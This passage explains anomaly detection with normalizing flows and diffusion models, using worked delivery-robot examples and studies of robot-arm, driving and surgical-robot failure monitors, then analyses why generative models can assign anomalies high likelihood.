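A *normalizing flow* gives the exact log density of an input, whereas a VAE gives only a lower bound. The flow is an invertible network $f$ that maps an input $x$ to a point $z = f(x)$ with the same number of coordinates. Training adjusts $f$ until non-anomalous data map to points that resemble draws from a standard normal distribution. The density of $x$ depends on the density at $z$ and on how much $f$ stretches or squeezes the space around $x$.

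### The change of variables

Suppose that the delivery robot's distance from the left wall of a corridor follows a normal distribution with a mean of 2 metres and a standard deviation of 0.5. A flow for this one number only has to subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{x - 2}{0.5}.$$

A strip of corridor one centimetre wide becomes an interval of length 0.02 on the $z$ axis. Both contain the same probability, so the density over $x$ must be twice the density over $z$. In general, $p_X(x)\,|dx| = p_Z(z)\,|dz|$, and therefore

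$$\log p_X(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\frac{df}{dx}\right|.$$

The slope here is 2, which adds $\ln 2 = 0.693$ to the log density. The standard normal distribution adds $-0.919 - z^2/2$. At $x = 2$, where $z = 0$, the log density is therefore $-0.919 + 0.693 = -0.23$. At $x = 3.5$, where $z = 3$, it is $-0.23 - 4.5 = -4.73$. The anomaly scores are the negatives of these values, 0.23 and 4.73.

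The slope is the same everywhere in this example, so it doesn't affect which distance scores higher. In a non-linear flow, the slope varies and can affect the ranking. Suppose the robot usually keeps to one side, and a flow maps two distances to $z = -1$ and $z = 1$ with slopes of 4 and 0.5. Both points lie equally far from the centre of the normal distribution, but the log densities of the two distances are $-0.03$ and $-2.11$. Under this flow, the robot is eight times as likely to be near the first distance as near the second, and the difference comes entirely from the slopes.

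With $D$ inputs, the matrix of partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x$, called the Jacobian, takes the place of the slope. The absolute value of its determinant measures how much $f$ changes volumes:

$$\log p_X(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

If $f$ is a chain of simpler steps, their log determinants add up. Computing the determinant of an arbitrary $D \times D$ matrix takes time that grows with the cube of $D$, so most flows use steps whose determinants are easy to compute.

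### Coupling layers

A popular choice is the *affine coupling layer*. It copies the first $d$ coordinates unchanged and uses them to scale and shift the rest:

$$y_{1:d} = x_{1:d}, \qquad y_{d+1:D} = x_{d+1:D} \odot \exp\big(\sigma(x_{1:d})\big) + \mu(x_{1:d}).$$

Here $\odot$ denotes elementwise multiplication, and $\sigma$ and $\mu$ are neural networks. To invert the layer, a program reads $x_{1:d}$ from the output, recomputes the scale and shift, and undoes them. Because it never inverts $\sigma$ or $\mu$, these networks can be arbitrarily complex.

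The determinant takes little computation for a related reason. The copied coordinates do not depend on the others, and each scaled coordinate depends on only one coordinate of its own group. This makes the Jacobian triangular, so its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries. The log determinant is then the sum of the outputs of $\sigma$, which the program has already computed.

For example, let $x_1$ be the speed that the delivery robot's computer commands and $x_2$ the speed that its sensors measure, in metres per second. A coupling layer could learn $\sigma = \ln 10$ and $\mu = -10x_1$, which gives $y_2 = 10(x_2 - x_1)$. If the command is 1.0 and the measurement is 1.05, $y_2$ is 0.5, a typical value. If the wheels slip and the measurement drops to 0.5, $y_2$ is $-5$, far out in the tail. The same measurement after a command of 0.5 would give $y_2 = 0$. One layer leaves $x_1$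 unchanged, so a flow stacks several layers and reorders the coordinates between them.

The *masked autoregressive flow* (MAF) is more flexible than a coupling layer. It scales and shifts each coordinate with functions of all the coordinates before it, so its Jacobian is also triangular. A coupling layer is the special case in which the scales and shifts depend only on the copied coordinates.

### From segments to a whole trip

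A flow takes a fixed number of inputs, but trajectories vary in length. *Anomaly Detection in Trajectory Data with Normalizing Flows* (Dias, Mattos and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method called GRADINGS, which cuts each trajectory into overlapping segments of equal length and joins the latitude, longitude and time of every point in a segment into one vector. A flow computes the negative log density of each segment, and the mean or median of these values is the trajectory's score. Because the vector includes time, a common route taken at an unusual hour can score high.

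To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first test of normalizing flows on anomalous trajectories. On GPS tracks from Microsoft's GeoLife dataset, the version with MAF outperformed both a mixture of normal distributions and the local outlier factor, an older method that compares how densely points are packed around a given point with how densely they are packed around its neighbours.

Whether a trip's score is the mean or the median of its segment scores affects which faults a monitor detects. If 90 of a trip's 100 segments score 2 and a fault raises the other ten to 30, the mean is 4.8 but the median is still 2, so a monitor that uses the median would miss the fault. The median works better when a few noisy GPS points produce extreme scores in an otherwise normal trip, because those scores have little effect on it.

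### Conditioning on the robot and its task

A cup rising from a table is normal if it is inside a closed gripper but anomalous if it is next to an open one. A *conditional* flow, like a conditional VAE, takes such context as an extra input $c$, which it passes to $\sigma$ and $\mu$. Its score is $-\log p(x \mid c)$.

*RC-NF* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds such a flow for robot arms. A segmentation network outlines the relevant objects in the camera image, and a program samples a grid of points within each outline. The input $x$ contains the image positions of these points over a window of 12 steps. The condition $c$ contains the arm's joint angles, gripper state and pose, plus a code for the current task. Each coupling layer copies the first half of the window and uses it, with $c$, to scale and shift the second half.

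The task code also changes the target of the flow. In the usual setup, all normal data should land around zero. RC-NF instead gives each task its own centre $\mu_{\text{task}}$, derived from one of several widely spaced points on a sphere, so that

$$\log p_Z(z \mid c) = \text{const} - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z - \mu_{\text{task}}\rVert^2.$$

A movement that would be normal for a different task should then land near the wrong centre and score high.

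Zhou and colleagues trained the model on successful demonstrations and removed parts of it to measure what each contributes. On LIBERO-Anomaly-10, their set of simulated faults, the full model had an average AUROC of 0.931, which fell to 0.864 without the task code and 0.715 without the robot's state. The robot's state mattered most when the gripper failed to close, because the object then stays where it is and only a comparison with the arm reveals the problem. For a harder test of the task code, they considered a robot that puts a book into the wrong compartment, and added training demonstrations in which that compartment was the right one. The full model's AUROC hardly changed, but that of the model without the task code fell to about 0.6.

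The formula for Zhou and colleagues' score covers only the object's motion *given* the robot's state, although they describe the score as a check on the joint distribution of robot and object. If the arm takes a strange path and the object follows as expected, the score need not be high. It may still rise because the networks behave unpredictably for unfamiliar robot states, but designers can't rely on this.

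RC-NF was also tested on a real robot arm that had to put a ball into an open drawer, controlled by a general-purpose policy called $\pi_0$. When the drawer closed halfway through the task, $\pi_0$ on its own carried on and failed. With the monitor, the score crossed its threshold and the arm paused, so a higher-level planner (a person or a language model) could have the drawer reopened. In another run, an experimenter took the ball from the gripper and put it back on the table. The alarm started a routine that moved the arm back towards its starting position until the score returned to normal, and then $\pi_0$ resumed. Later the ball rolled behind the gripper, and the same routine corrected the arm's path.

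One check takes 86.7 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, including 50 for the segmentation and 30 for the flow. Zhou and colleagues describe the real trials case by case and report no success rates. The trials are therefore good evidence that an alarm can arrive early enough to be useful, but they don't show how often it will.

### Continuous flows

Coupling layers get their cheap determinant by restricting what each layer can do. A *continuous normalizing flow* has no such restriction. It replaces the chain of layers with a movement through space, which a neural network $v_\theta$ steers by giving a velocity for every position $z$ and time $t$:

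$$\frac{dz_t}{dt} = v_\theta(z_t, t).$$

This is an ordinary differential equation (ODE). To generate data, a program starts from random noise at $t = 0$ and follows the velocities to a realistic data point at $t = 1$. To score an observation, the program follows the velocities backwards from the observation to the noise. Paths of a smooth velocity field never cross, so the map is invertible regardless of the network's architecture.

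*Flow matching* is a way to train the network without solving the ODE. Each training step draws a noise sample $z_0$, a data point $z_1$ and a time $t$, and places a point on the straight line between the two samples, $z_t = (1-t)z_0 + t z_1$. The network should output the velocity along that line:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(z_t, t) - (z_1 - z_0)\big\rVert^2.$$

Many such lines pass through the same point, so the network can only learn their average velocity there. Following these average velocities still transforms the noise distribution into the data distribution, although individual paths may curve.

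The density changes along the way. Where neighbouring paths spread apart, the same probability occupies more space and the density falls. The *divergence* of the velocity field measures this spreading. It is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix of derivatives $\partial v_\theta/\partial z$, and it leads to

$$\log p(z_1) = \log p_0(z_0) - \int_0^1 \mathrm{Tr}\left(\frac{\partial v_\theta}{\partial z_t}\right) dt.$$

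In the corridor example, using a velocity field gives the same log density as before. One field that carries the standard normal distribution onto the distribution of distances is $v(x,t) = 2 - 0.5\,(x - 2t)/(1 - 0.5t)$. Its divergence is $-0.5/(1 - 0.5t)$, which integrates to $\ln 0.5 = -0.693$ from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$. Subtracting this integral adds 0.693 to the log density, as the slope of 2 did.

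For a large network, this integral takes the most computation, because the exact trace requires one derivative per coordinate at every point where the solver evaluates the velocity. A common shortcut, Hutchinson's estimator, estimates the trace by multiplying the matrix of derivatives by random vectors. The estimate is correct on average, but it adds noise to the anomaly score.

### Compressing the trajectory first

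*Conditional Flow Matching for Continuous Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Guillen-Perez, 2026) reduces the number of coordinates until computing the exact trace is practical. Its system, Deep-Flow, scores eight seconds of driving at ten positions per second, or 160 coordinates. Most of these are redundant because cars move smoothly. Principal component analysis, fitted to human driving, reduces them to 12 while keeping more than 99% of the variance, and Deep-Flow rescales each to unit variance. The solver takes 20 steps with four velocity evaluations each, and each evaluation requires 12 derivatives instead of 160. Because the trace is exact, the same trajectory always gets the same score.

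The velocity network also receives the scene: up to 32 nearby road users, 256 pieces of the map, the traffic lights and the lane the driver was heading for. Without this lane, the model would spread its probability over every exit of a junction, and a low density might only mean that the driver took a less common exit. Deep-Flow picks the lane closest to the car's last recorded position, so the score requires the complete eight seconds and suits an audit of recorded drives better than a live alarm.

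Compression also hides some faults. The 12 components describe smooth movements, so a rapid steering wobble mostly disappears before the flow scores the trajectory, and the score does not include what was removed. Guillen-Perez found that with only six components, the model cut corners in roundabouts and sharp turns. Using 12 reduced the position error by 15% at complex urban intersections, although some corner-cutting remained.

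Guillen-Perez gives winding and jerky drives more weight when training Deep-Flow, because routine cruising would otherwise dominate. But a flow trained on weighted data learns the weighted distribution, in which hard braking is more common than on real roads. Deep-Flow's likelihoods are exact only for that distribution, so hard braking will get a lower anomaly score than its true frequency warrants. This may be one reason the score agrees only moderately with a set of hard-braking and swerving events (AUROC 0.766).

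### Scoring the noise instead of the density

A robot that works from camera images needs more than twelve coordinates. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used observations that combine image features with the robot's own state, giving 274 coordinates in the smallest task and 6,732 in the largest. Their system, FAIL-Detect, leaves out the divergence. It follows the flow from the observation $O$ to the corresponding noise $Z_O$ and uses the squared length $\lVert Z_O\rVert^2$ as the score. For familiar observations, $Z_O$ should resemble a draw from a standard normal distribution, whose log density is a constant minus half this squared length. Xu and colleagues call this score logpZO and the full log density of the observation logpO.

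Dropping the divergence loses the information that the slopes carried in the corridor example. The two distances with $z = \pm 1$ had densities that differed by a factor of eight, but logpZO would give them the same score. Xu and colleagues still expected logpZO to work better, because estimating the divergence in hundreds of dimensions can introduce larger errors than leaving it out.

The score's meaning depends on how it is calculated. The paper's main text describes solving the ODE, but the step-by-step account in the appendix uses a single step, adding the network's initial velocity to the observation. The network's input at that step is the observation with no noise mixed in. Because training pairs observations with noise at random, the network can't infer the noise sample from this input, and its best prediction is the average noise, which is zero. A perfectly trained network would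 therefore send every familiar observation to zero, whereas the full ODE would spread them over a normal distribution. The length of the one-step $Z_O$ is therefore not a likelihood, but a large value can be a useful warning that the network has failed to send the observation close to zero, which it does well for familiar inputs.

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores, most of them adapted from other uses:

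| Score | Input | A high score means that |
|---|---|---|
| logpZO | Observation | the recovered noise lies far from zero |
| logpO | Observation | the estimated density is low |
| CFM | Observation | the path from observation to noise is strongly curved |
| RND | Observation and action | a network fails to imitate a fixed random network, as it learned to do on normal data |
| DER | Observation and action | a model of the action has little evidence to go on |
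| NatPN | Observation | a model that sorts observations into clusters has little evidence to go on |
| PCA-kmeans | Observation | the image features are far from every cluster of training features |
| SPARC | Action | the planned movement is jerky |
| STAC | Action | two successive plans disagree where they overlap |

The simulated tests used four tasks from the Robomimic benchmark: placing a square nut on a peg, moving a can between bins, assembling a frame, and passing a hammer from one arm to another. Each task had a normal version and one in which the camera jumped ten centimetres upwards during the run. On hardware, a two-armed robot folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. Xu and colleagues disturbed the robot by pulling the towel away, crumpling it beforehand, placing an unfamiliar spatula next to it, or supplying a green towel when the training data contained only white and grey ones.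 The detectors learned only from successful runs and had to distinguish failed runs from successful ones.

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that pass without an alarm. With the best score chosen for each case, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on hardware. For example, a detector that catches 62% of failures and raises false alarms on 10% of successes has a balanced accuracy of 76%. Because the best scores were chosen after the results were known, a designer who has to choose one score in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

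That score would probably be logpZO, though its lead is less clear than it looks. In simulation, it came first in nine of 16 comparisons according to the results caption, or ten according to the text, while STAC came first in four and RND in two. Half of these comparisons use weighted accuracy, which multiplies the detection rate by the share of *successful* runs. When the policy succeeds in 98% of runs, as in the normal version of the can task, a detector that always raises an alarm would score 0.98. Xu and colleagues write that logpZO did especially well on weighted accuracy, while RND was better balanced between failures and successes. On hardware, logpZO came first in seven of 12 comparisons and RND in none, but each comparison used only 20 or 50 runs.

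logpZO has a much clearer advantage in speed. It takes about 0.04 seconds per step to compute, while STAC, which samples 256 plans at every step, takes 1.45 seconds. Xu and colleagues considered STAC too slow to run on the real robot. In simulation, STAC usually raised its alarm only after a successful run would have ended, partly because its threshold was constant. With the time-varying threshold that the other scores used, its average detection time for the nut task fell from 352 to 119 steps, compared with 151 steps for a successful run.

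Many of logpZO's alarms coincided with visible events, such as the nut slipping out of the gripper. Xu and colleagues also noticed that the learned scores sometimes relied on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, and made little use of the images.

### Adding time and commands

FAIL-Detect scores at most two recent observations at a time, so it can miss faults that consist of ordinary images in the wrong order. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies the noise score to changes between images. Its detector, FoMo-FD, compresses each camera image to 2,048 numbers. A flow-matching model learns the distribution of the image four steps ahead, given four recent images and the commands the robot receives in between. Once the real image arrives, FoMo-FD transports it back to noise,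 conditioned on the same images and commands, and uses the squared length of the result as the score. This takes a single solver step, which evaluates the network four times along the path.

Huang and colleagues tested FoMo-FD on four tasks with the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a surgical robot. Two tasks were simulated (picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post), and two used real hardware (pulling back artificial tissue and inserting a shunt). The test set contained 80 successful runs and 320 failures of 20 kinds. With the camera on the robot's wrist, FoMo-FD detected 95.6% of the failures and raised a false alarm in 2.5% of the successful runs. An adapted version of logpZO detected 61.9% at the same false-alarm rate.

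The results for individual faults explain most of the gap. The table shows how many failures each detector caught with the wrist camera.

| Fault | FoMo-FD | FoMo-FD without commands | logpZO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm moves differently than commanded (needle task) | 20 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Needle slips in the gripper | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Arm drifts sideways (ring task) | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
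| Camera image freezes | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Needle starts in an unfamiliar place | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Shunt misaligned | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| All 20 kinds | 95.6% | 83.4% | 61.9% |

A frozen image looks normal on its own and becomes suspicious only when the robot has received a command to move, so the version without commands misses it too. Huang and colleagues point out that a simple dedicated check would also detect a frozen camera.

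The detection rate depends on how the model is used to score a trajectory, as well as on the model itself. Scoring the distance between the real image and a single predicted image from the same network gave a detection rate of only 19.7%. The same commands can normally lead to several different images, and this score penalizes all but the predicted one. Scoring by the spread of the model's predictions gave only 4.1%, because the spread measures how uncertain the model is and doesn't take the real image into account.

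FoMo-FD is much weaker with the fixed camera that overlooks the workspace, and caught only 46.2% of the failures. When the needle started in an unfamiliar place, it caught three of 20 failures, while logpZO caught 19. Huang and colleagues suggest that the conditional score is less effective when the recent images are already abnormal, because it then measures how plausibly one abnormal image follows from another. This is the first section's distinction between unfamiliar states and changed dynamics, and running two detectors can cover both. With the fixed camera, letting either FoMo-FD or logpZO raise the alarm increased the detection rate to 64.1%, with no false alarms in the 80 successful runs.

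Over four training runs with different random seeds, the wrist-camera detector averaged a 93.4% detection rate and a 4.7% false-alarm rate. When it caught a failure, the first alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after onset. It caught 98.7% of the failures the experimenters caused on purpose but only 87.8% of those the policy produced by itself, which are probably the better guide to what an operator would experience. All the demonstrations came from one operator and all the tissue was artificial, so performance in a real operation is unknown.

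### Denoising as a test for unfamiliar actions

Diffusion models also turn noise into data, but they learn to remove noise from a corrupted example. This provides a score that needs neither an ODE nor a density. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this score in *offline reinforcement learning*, which trains a policy from a fixed log without further trials. The estimated value of an action missing from the log can be far too high, and the policy then learns to choose that action. The paper's method, DOSER, must therefore detect OOD actions during training.

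It takes an action $a_0$ in state $s$, adds random noise $\epsilon$ of strength $\sigma$, and asks the diffusion model $D$ to restore the original in one pass. The score is the error:

$$\mathcal{E}(s, a_0) = \big\lVert a_0 - D(a_0 + \sigma\epsilon,\, \sigma,\, s)\big\rVert.$$

An action counts as OOD if its error exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on the training log. The added noise makes it hard for the network to copy its input, a weakness of the autoencoders in the previous section.

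Suppose the delivery robot always passes a pillar on the left ($a = -1$) or on the right ($a = 1$), equally often. The ideal denoiser for this log returns $\tanh(a_t/\sigma^2)$ for a noisy action $a_t$. With $\sigma = 0.3$ and $\epsilon = 1$, it restores the normal action 1 almost perfectly. The action 0, which leads straight into the pillar, becomes 0.3, and the denoiser returns 0.997, an error of nearly 1. A single Gaussian fitted to the same log would assign its highest density to 0.

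But the noise level has to be right. With $\sigma = 3$ and the same $\epsilon$, the normal action has an error of 0.58 and the collision course only 0.32, because the denoiser can recover little from such a noisy input and returns something near the average. The error also depends on the noise draw. With $\sigma = 0.3$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the collision course has an error of only 0.32. Wang and colleagues report that averaging over several noise levels makes the detector more robust, which fits this example.

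In a simple navigation task, only the diffusion score separated familiar from unfamiliar actions across the whole range. The three alternatives tested were the reconstruction error of a conditional VAE, the disagreement among several dynamics models, and the uncertainty estimated by randomly switching off parts of a network. The diffusion score also outperformed the conditional VAE on every dataset tested from D4RL, a standard collection of logs for offline RL.

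DOSER penalizes some out-of-distribution (OOD) actions and rewards others. A learned dynamics model predicts the state an OOD action would lead to, and a second diffusion model checks whether that state is familiar. DOSER penalizes the action if the state is unfamiliar or has a lower value than the state the best familiar action would lead to. Otherwise, it gives the action a bonus. On nine D4RL datasets of simulated walking and running, where 100 corresponds to an expert policy, the resulting policies averaged 93.2, compared with 93.0 for the best competitor, A2PR. On two datasets in which a robot hand manipulates a pen, DOSER averaged 83.6, compared with 72.7 for the next best method, but one of DOSER's two results varied by 14.7 points between training runs.

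These scores measure the policy and provide little evidence about the detector. The closest thing to a separate test of the detector is a version of DOSER that penalizes every OOD action equally. It averages 91.6 on the nine datasets. SVR, an earlier method that also penalizes all OOD actions but identifies them with a conditional VAE, averages 91.4. The two methods differ in other ways, but the small gap suggests that a better OOD detector does not necessarily produce a much better policy.

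## Why can a generative model give an anomalous trajectory a high likelihood?

A detector that uses $-\log p(x)$ as its score only works if anomalies have a lower density than normal data. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) describes image models that fail this condition by a wide margin. One of them, Glow, is a flow made of coupling layers. After training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, it gave higher likelihoods on average to photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39. Bits per dimension is the negative base-2 log density divided by the number of inputs, so a lower value means a more likely image. With 3,072 inputs per image, the average log density of the house numbers was about 3,300 bits higher.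 A VAE and a model that predicts one pixel at a time had the same problem, now often called the *likelihood paradox*.

The paradox is not symmetric, since a Glow model trained on the house numbers in SVHN did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 photographs. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to the pixel values, which have about the same mean in both datasets but vary less in SVHN. The house numbers therefore lie inside the region that the CIFAR-10 photographs cover. If this carries over to trajectories, a detector trained on varied driving is most likely to miss a fault that makes the vehicle's behaviour unusually uniform.

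Researchers have since proposed several causes. One is that the model fits the distribution imperfectly. Two others, typicality and the choice of coordinates, would remain even if the model had learned the distribution perfectly.

### The most likely point is not a typical one

The eight-second drives of the previous section have 160 coordinates. In a standard normal distribution with that many dimensions, the log density falls with the squared distance from the centre:

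$$\log p(0) - \log p(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2.$$

The squared distance of a random sample from the centre averages 160, so the log-density at the centre is about 80 nats higher than at a typical sample. Yet samples almost never fall near the centre, because the region around it is so small that it contains almost no probability despite its high density. About 95% of samples lie at a distance between 11.3 and 14.0, and the chance of one falling within half the typical distance is below one in $10^{22}$.

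Suppose a model predicts the delivery robot's next position by extending its last movement, and divides each prediction error by its usual size. On normal trips, the errors resemble draws from a standard normal distribution, because people, bumps and small steering corrections keep disturbing the robot. If the wheel motors lose power in the middle of a corridor, the robot stops, and extending its last movement then gives the right position every time. All 160 errors are close to zero, so the negative log-likelihood is about 80 nats lower than on a normal trip. Similarly, in the image experiments by Nalisnick and colleagues, images of a single colour were the most likely of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

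An alarm that requires a high score will therefore miss the stationary robot. So will scores that flag only a large noise norm, such as logpZO computed by solving the full differential equation. A normal trip would have a squared norm of around 160, and the stationary robot one of around 0. A second, lower threshold would catch the stationary robot, but not with the single-step version of logpZO, in which familiar observations should also land near zero.

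A *typicality test* formalizes the two-sided threshold. It compares the average negative log-likelihood of $N$ inputs with its expected value for normal data, the entropy $H$, and raises an alarm if

$$\left| -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n) - H \right| > \epsilon.$$

In the robot example, the negative log-likelihood of normal trips has a standard deviation of about 9 nats, so the stationary robot is roughly nine standard deviations too likely. Even a test with $N = 1$ would detect it.

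Images are harder for the typicality test. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), a follow-up with mostly the same authors, applied the test to a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The test flagged only 42% of the pairs of house-number images but every batch of ten, and it wrongly flagged about 1% of the CIFAR-10 batches. It had trouble telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) point out in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that no typicality test can detect foreign data whose likelihoods are distributed like those of normal data. They also object that real inputs rarely arrive in batches that are entirely normal or entirely foreign. This objection is weaker for trajectories, because a fault usually affects many consecutive steps. But neighbouring steps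 are similar, so ten of them contain less evidence than ten unrelated images.

Researchers still dispute whether typicality caused the original paradox. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reports that some blame errors in the estimated density instead. The 160-dimensional example proves only that a perfect model *can* fail in this way.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, start from the principle that, with unlimited data, what counts as an anomaly should not depend on how the data are represented, as long as no information is lost. For example, a fault is still a fault whether the log records metres or feet. Densities violate this principle because an invertible change of coordinates can stretch some regions, which lowers the density there, and squeeze others, which raises it.

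One dimension is enough to see the problem. In the earlier corridor example, the log density of the robot's distance $x$ from the left wall was $-0.23$ at 2 metres and $-4.73$ at 3.5 metres. Now replace each distance by its rank $u$, the share of normal distances that are smaller. This is the cumulative distribution function, whose slope is the density itself, so

$$p_U(u) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|du/dx|} = \frac{p_X(x)}{p_X(x)} = 1.$$

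Every rank has the same density, so a density score can no longer distinguish 2 metres from 3.5 metres, even though the ranks contain all the information that was in the distances. A typicality test also fails because every point has exactly the average log density.

Ordinary changes of units can reverse a likelihood ranking. Suppose the distance to the nearest person has a median of 2 metres and its natural logarithm is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

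| Distance | Density per metre | Density per unit of log distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 metres | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 4 metres | 0.08 | 0.31 |

Even when the density model is perfect, a monitor that works in metres ranks a distance of 4 metres as more anomalous than 0.5 metres, and one that works with logarithms ranks them the other way round.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that for essentially any desired positive scores, there is an invertible change of coordinates that turns the scores into densities. They also show that in two or more dimensions, an invertible map can swap the densities of any normal point and any anomalous point without changing the overall distribution. The map rotates a small region and leaves everything outside it unchanged. For flows, this means that two networks can both turn normal data into exactly standard Gaussian noise and still give the same trajectory noise vectors of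 different lengths. A score based on that length therefore depends partly on which of these maps training happens to find.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that likelihood cannot guarantee anomaly detection, but they acknowledge that coordinates are rarely chosen to hide faults. Their proofs do not establish how often a detector with sensible coordinates will fail. Choosing the inputs involves an assumption about what counts as an anomaly, and designers should state that assumption.

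### Dividing by a second density

A *likelihood ratio* makes that assumption explicit. It compares the density of the normal data with a background density $p_{\text{BG}}$:

$$z = -\log \frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{BG}}(x)}.$$

A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. If the background in the table's example is uniform over distances from 0 to 10 metres, the ratio is 3.1 at 0.5 metres and 0.78 at 4 metres, in either column's units. But if the background were uniform over the *logarithm* of the distance, the ratio would be higher at 4 metres than at 0.5 metres. The designer therefore still has to make a choice, but of background instead of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh describe the background as an explicit guess about how the anomalies are distributed.

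Kirichenko and colleagues describe an earlier version for images by Ren and colleagues, who argued that background pixels dominate the likelihood. A separate model learns the background statistics, and dividing the original likelihood by this model's likelihood removes their effect. For the delivery robot, the background model could learn from many kinds of indoor robots. Standing still would be easy to predict under both models, so its predictability would raise the ratio very little. *Likelihood regret*, a related method for VAEs, needs no background data. It measures how much an input's likelihood would improve if the model adjusted its latent distribution to that input alone.

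Serrà and colleagues observed that flows give simple images a high likelihood, so their *complexity correction* adjusts the likelihood by a measure of the image's complexity, such as its compressed size. A compressor assigns short codes to data that is probable under its implicit model, so Le Lan and Dinh count this as another ratio with a background distribution. Suppose that a normal trip has a negative log-likelihood of 400 bits and compresses to 380 bits, while the stationary robot's log has 100 bits and compresses to 20. Subtracting the compressed size gives scores of 20 and 80, so the stationary robot scores as more anomalous. The correction can also hide a fault. If a loose wheel makes the robot shake, the log might have 600 bits and compress to 590, which gives a score of 10, lower than the normal trip's.

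### Training constrains the density only near the data

Maximum likelihood training rewards high density at the training examples and limits density elsewhere only by requiring that the total probability be one. Kirichenko and colleagues' proof modifies a model by keeping its density unchanged in a tiny region around each training example and concentrating the remaining probability around any chosen foreign points. The training score stays the same, but the density at those points can be made arbitrarily high. The density a network assigns away from its training data therefore depends on its architecture and training procedure. VAE scores can fail similarly because, besides reconstructing some anomalies well, a VAE can give inputs far from the data a high latent density, as Šmídl, Bím and Pevný note in *Anomaly scores for generative models* (2019).

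In the flows that Kirichenko and colleagues examined, the coupling layers had learned to predict pixels from their neighbours. Such a layer raises the likelihood by scaling its inputs up, but the scaled values must stay near zero, so the layer first has to subtract an accurate prediction. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in any photograph, so a layer that relies on this similarity predicts house numbers as well as animals, and large areas of one colour are the easiest to predict. The network can distinguish the datasets, since the researchers successfully trained it to give one a high likelihood and another a low one.

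Trajectories have the same kind of local regularity, because a vehicle's next position nearly always lies close to an extension of its last movement. A flow that learns mainly this rule should give a high likelihood to any smooth drive, including one into oncoming traffic. This is an inference from the image results, since Kirichenko and colleagues did not test trajectories. They did test flows on tables of relatively meaningful measurements, and those flows correctly gave normal data the higher likelihood. A robot's joint angles and forces are probably more like such tables than like pixels.

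Restricting the capacity of the networks inside the coupling layers makes it harder for them to copy from neighbouring pixels. With this change, a flow trained on pictures of clothing correctly assigned them a higher likelihood than handwritten digits, but one trained on faces still assigned a slightly higher likelihood to house numbers. Replacing the pixels with 1,792 features from a pretrained image network worked better. The AUROC was close to 1 for flows trained on faces or house numbers, but only 0.73 for a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers.

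Work from 2025 and 2026 disagrees about what these results imply. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, defend likelihood and attribute its failures to pixel space. They computed it with the differential equation of a diffusion model on features from pretrained encoders, and it performed on par with the best other methods. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that a better density model can be a worse detector. Deliberately moving a Gaussian model's covariance towards the identity matrix lowered the likelihood of normal data but steadily improved detection, while a much more powerful diffusion transformer failed badly. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) similarly found that partly trained flows match and mostly outperform fully trained ones,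 especially when the out-of-distribution images differ in content. However, Nalisnick and colleagues had found that house numbers remained more likely at every stage of training, so stopping early does not reliably fix the problem.

These findings are compatible, since good features can make density a useful score, but improving the density estimate does not by itself make the score more useful. This is consistent with Le Lan and Dinh's argument. Likelihood on held-out normal trips is therefore a poor basis for choosing among flows for a monitor.

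An ensemble is another way to address errors of fit, because several networks should agree near the training data and may differ elsewhere. Averaging their likelihoods is not enough; Nalisnick and colleagues did this with five Glows and got nearly the same result as with one. Choi and colleagues instead used the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC), which is the mean log-likelihood across the ensemble minus its variance. Kirichenko and colleagues report that WAIC detected foreign images accurately on some of the difficult pairs of datasets. WAIC cannot help with typicality or the choice of coordinates, because perfect models would agree on every input and the variance would be zero.

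### Testing whether the latent variables follow a prescribed course

All these remedies reduce the model's output to one or a few numbers, as *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) observes. With a sequence, a monitor can instead test the joint pattern of a run of latent variables. Baumgartner, de Souza da Silva and Urteaga (2026) built a detector on this idea in *Anomaly detection in time-series via inductive biases in the latent space*.

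They use a conditional flow that maps each observation $x_t$, given a window of earlier observations, to a latent point $z_t$. The usual flow would aim for the same standard normal distribution at every step. Theirs aims for a normal distribution whose mean moves according to a fixed kind of rule:

$$z_t \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_t, I), \qquad \mu_t = A\mu_{t-1} + b.$$

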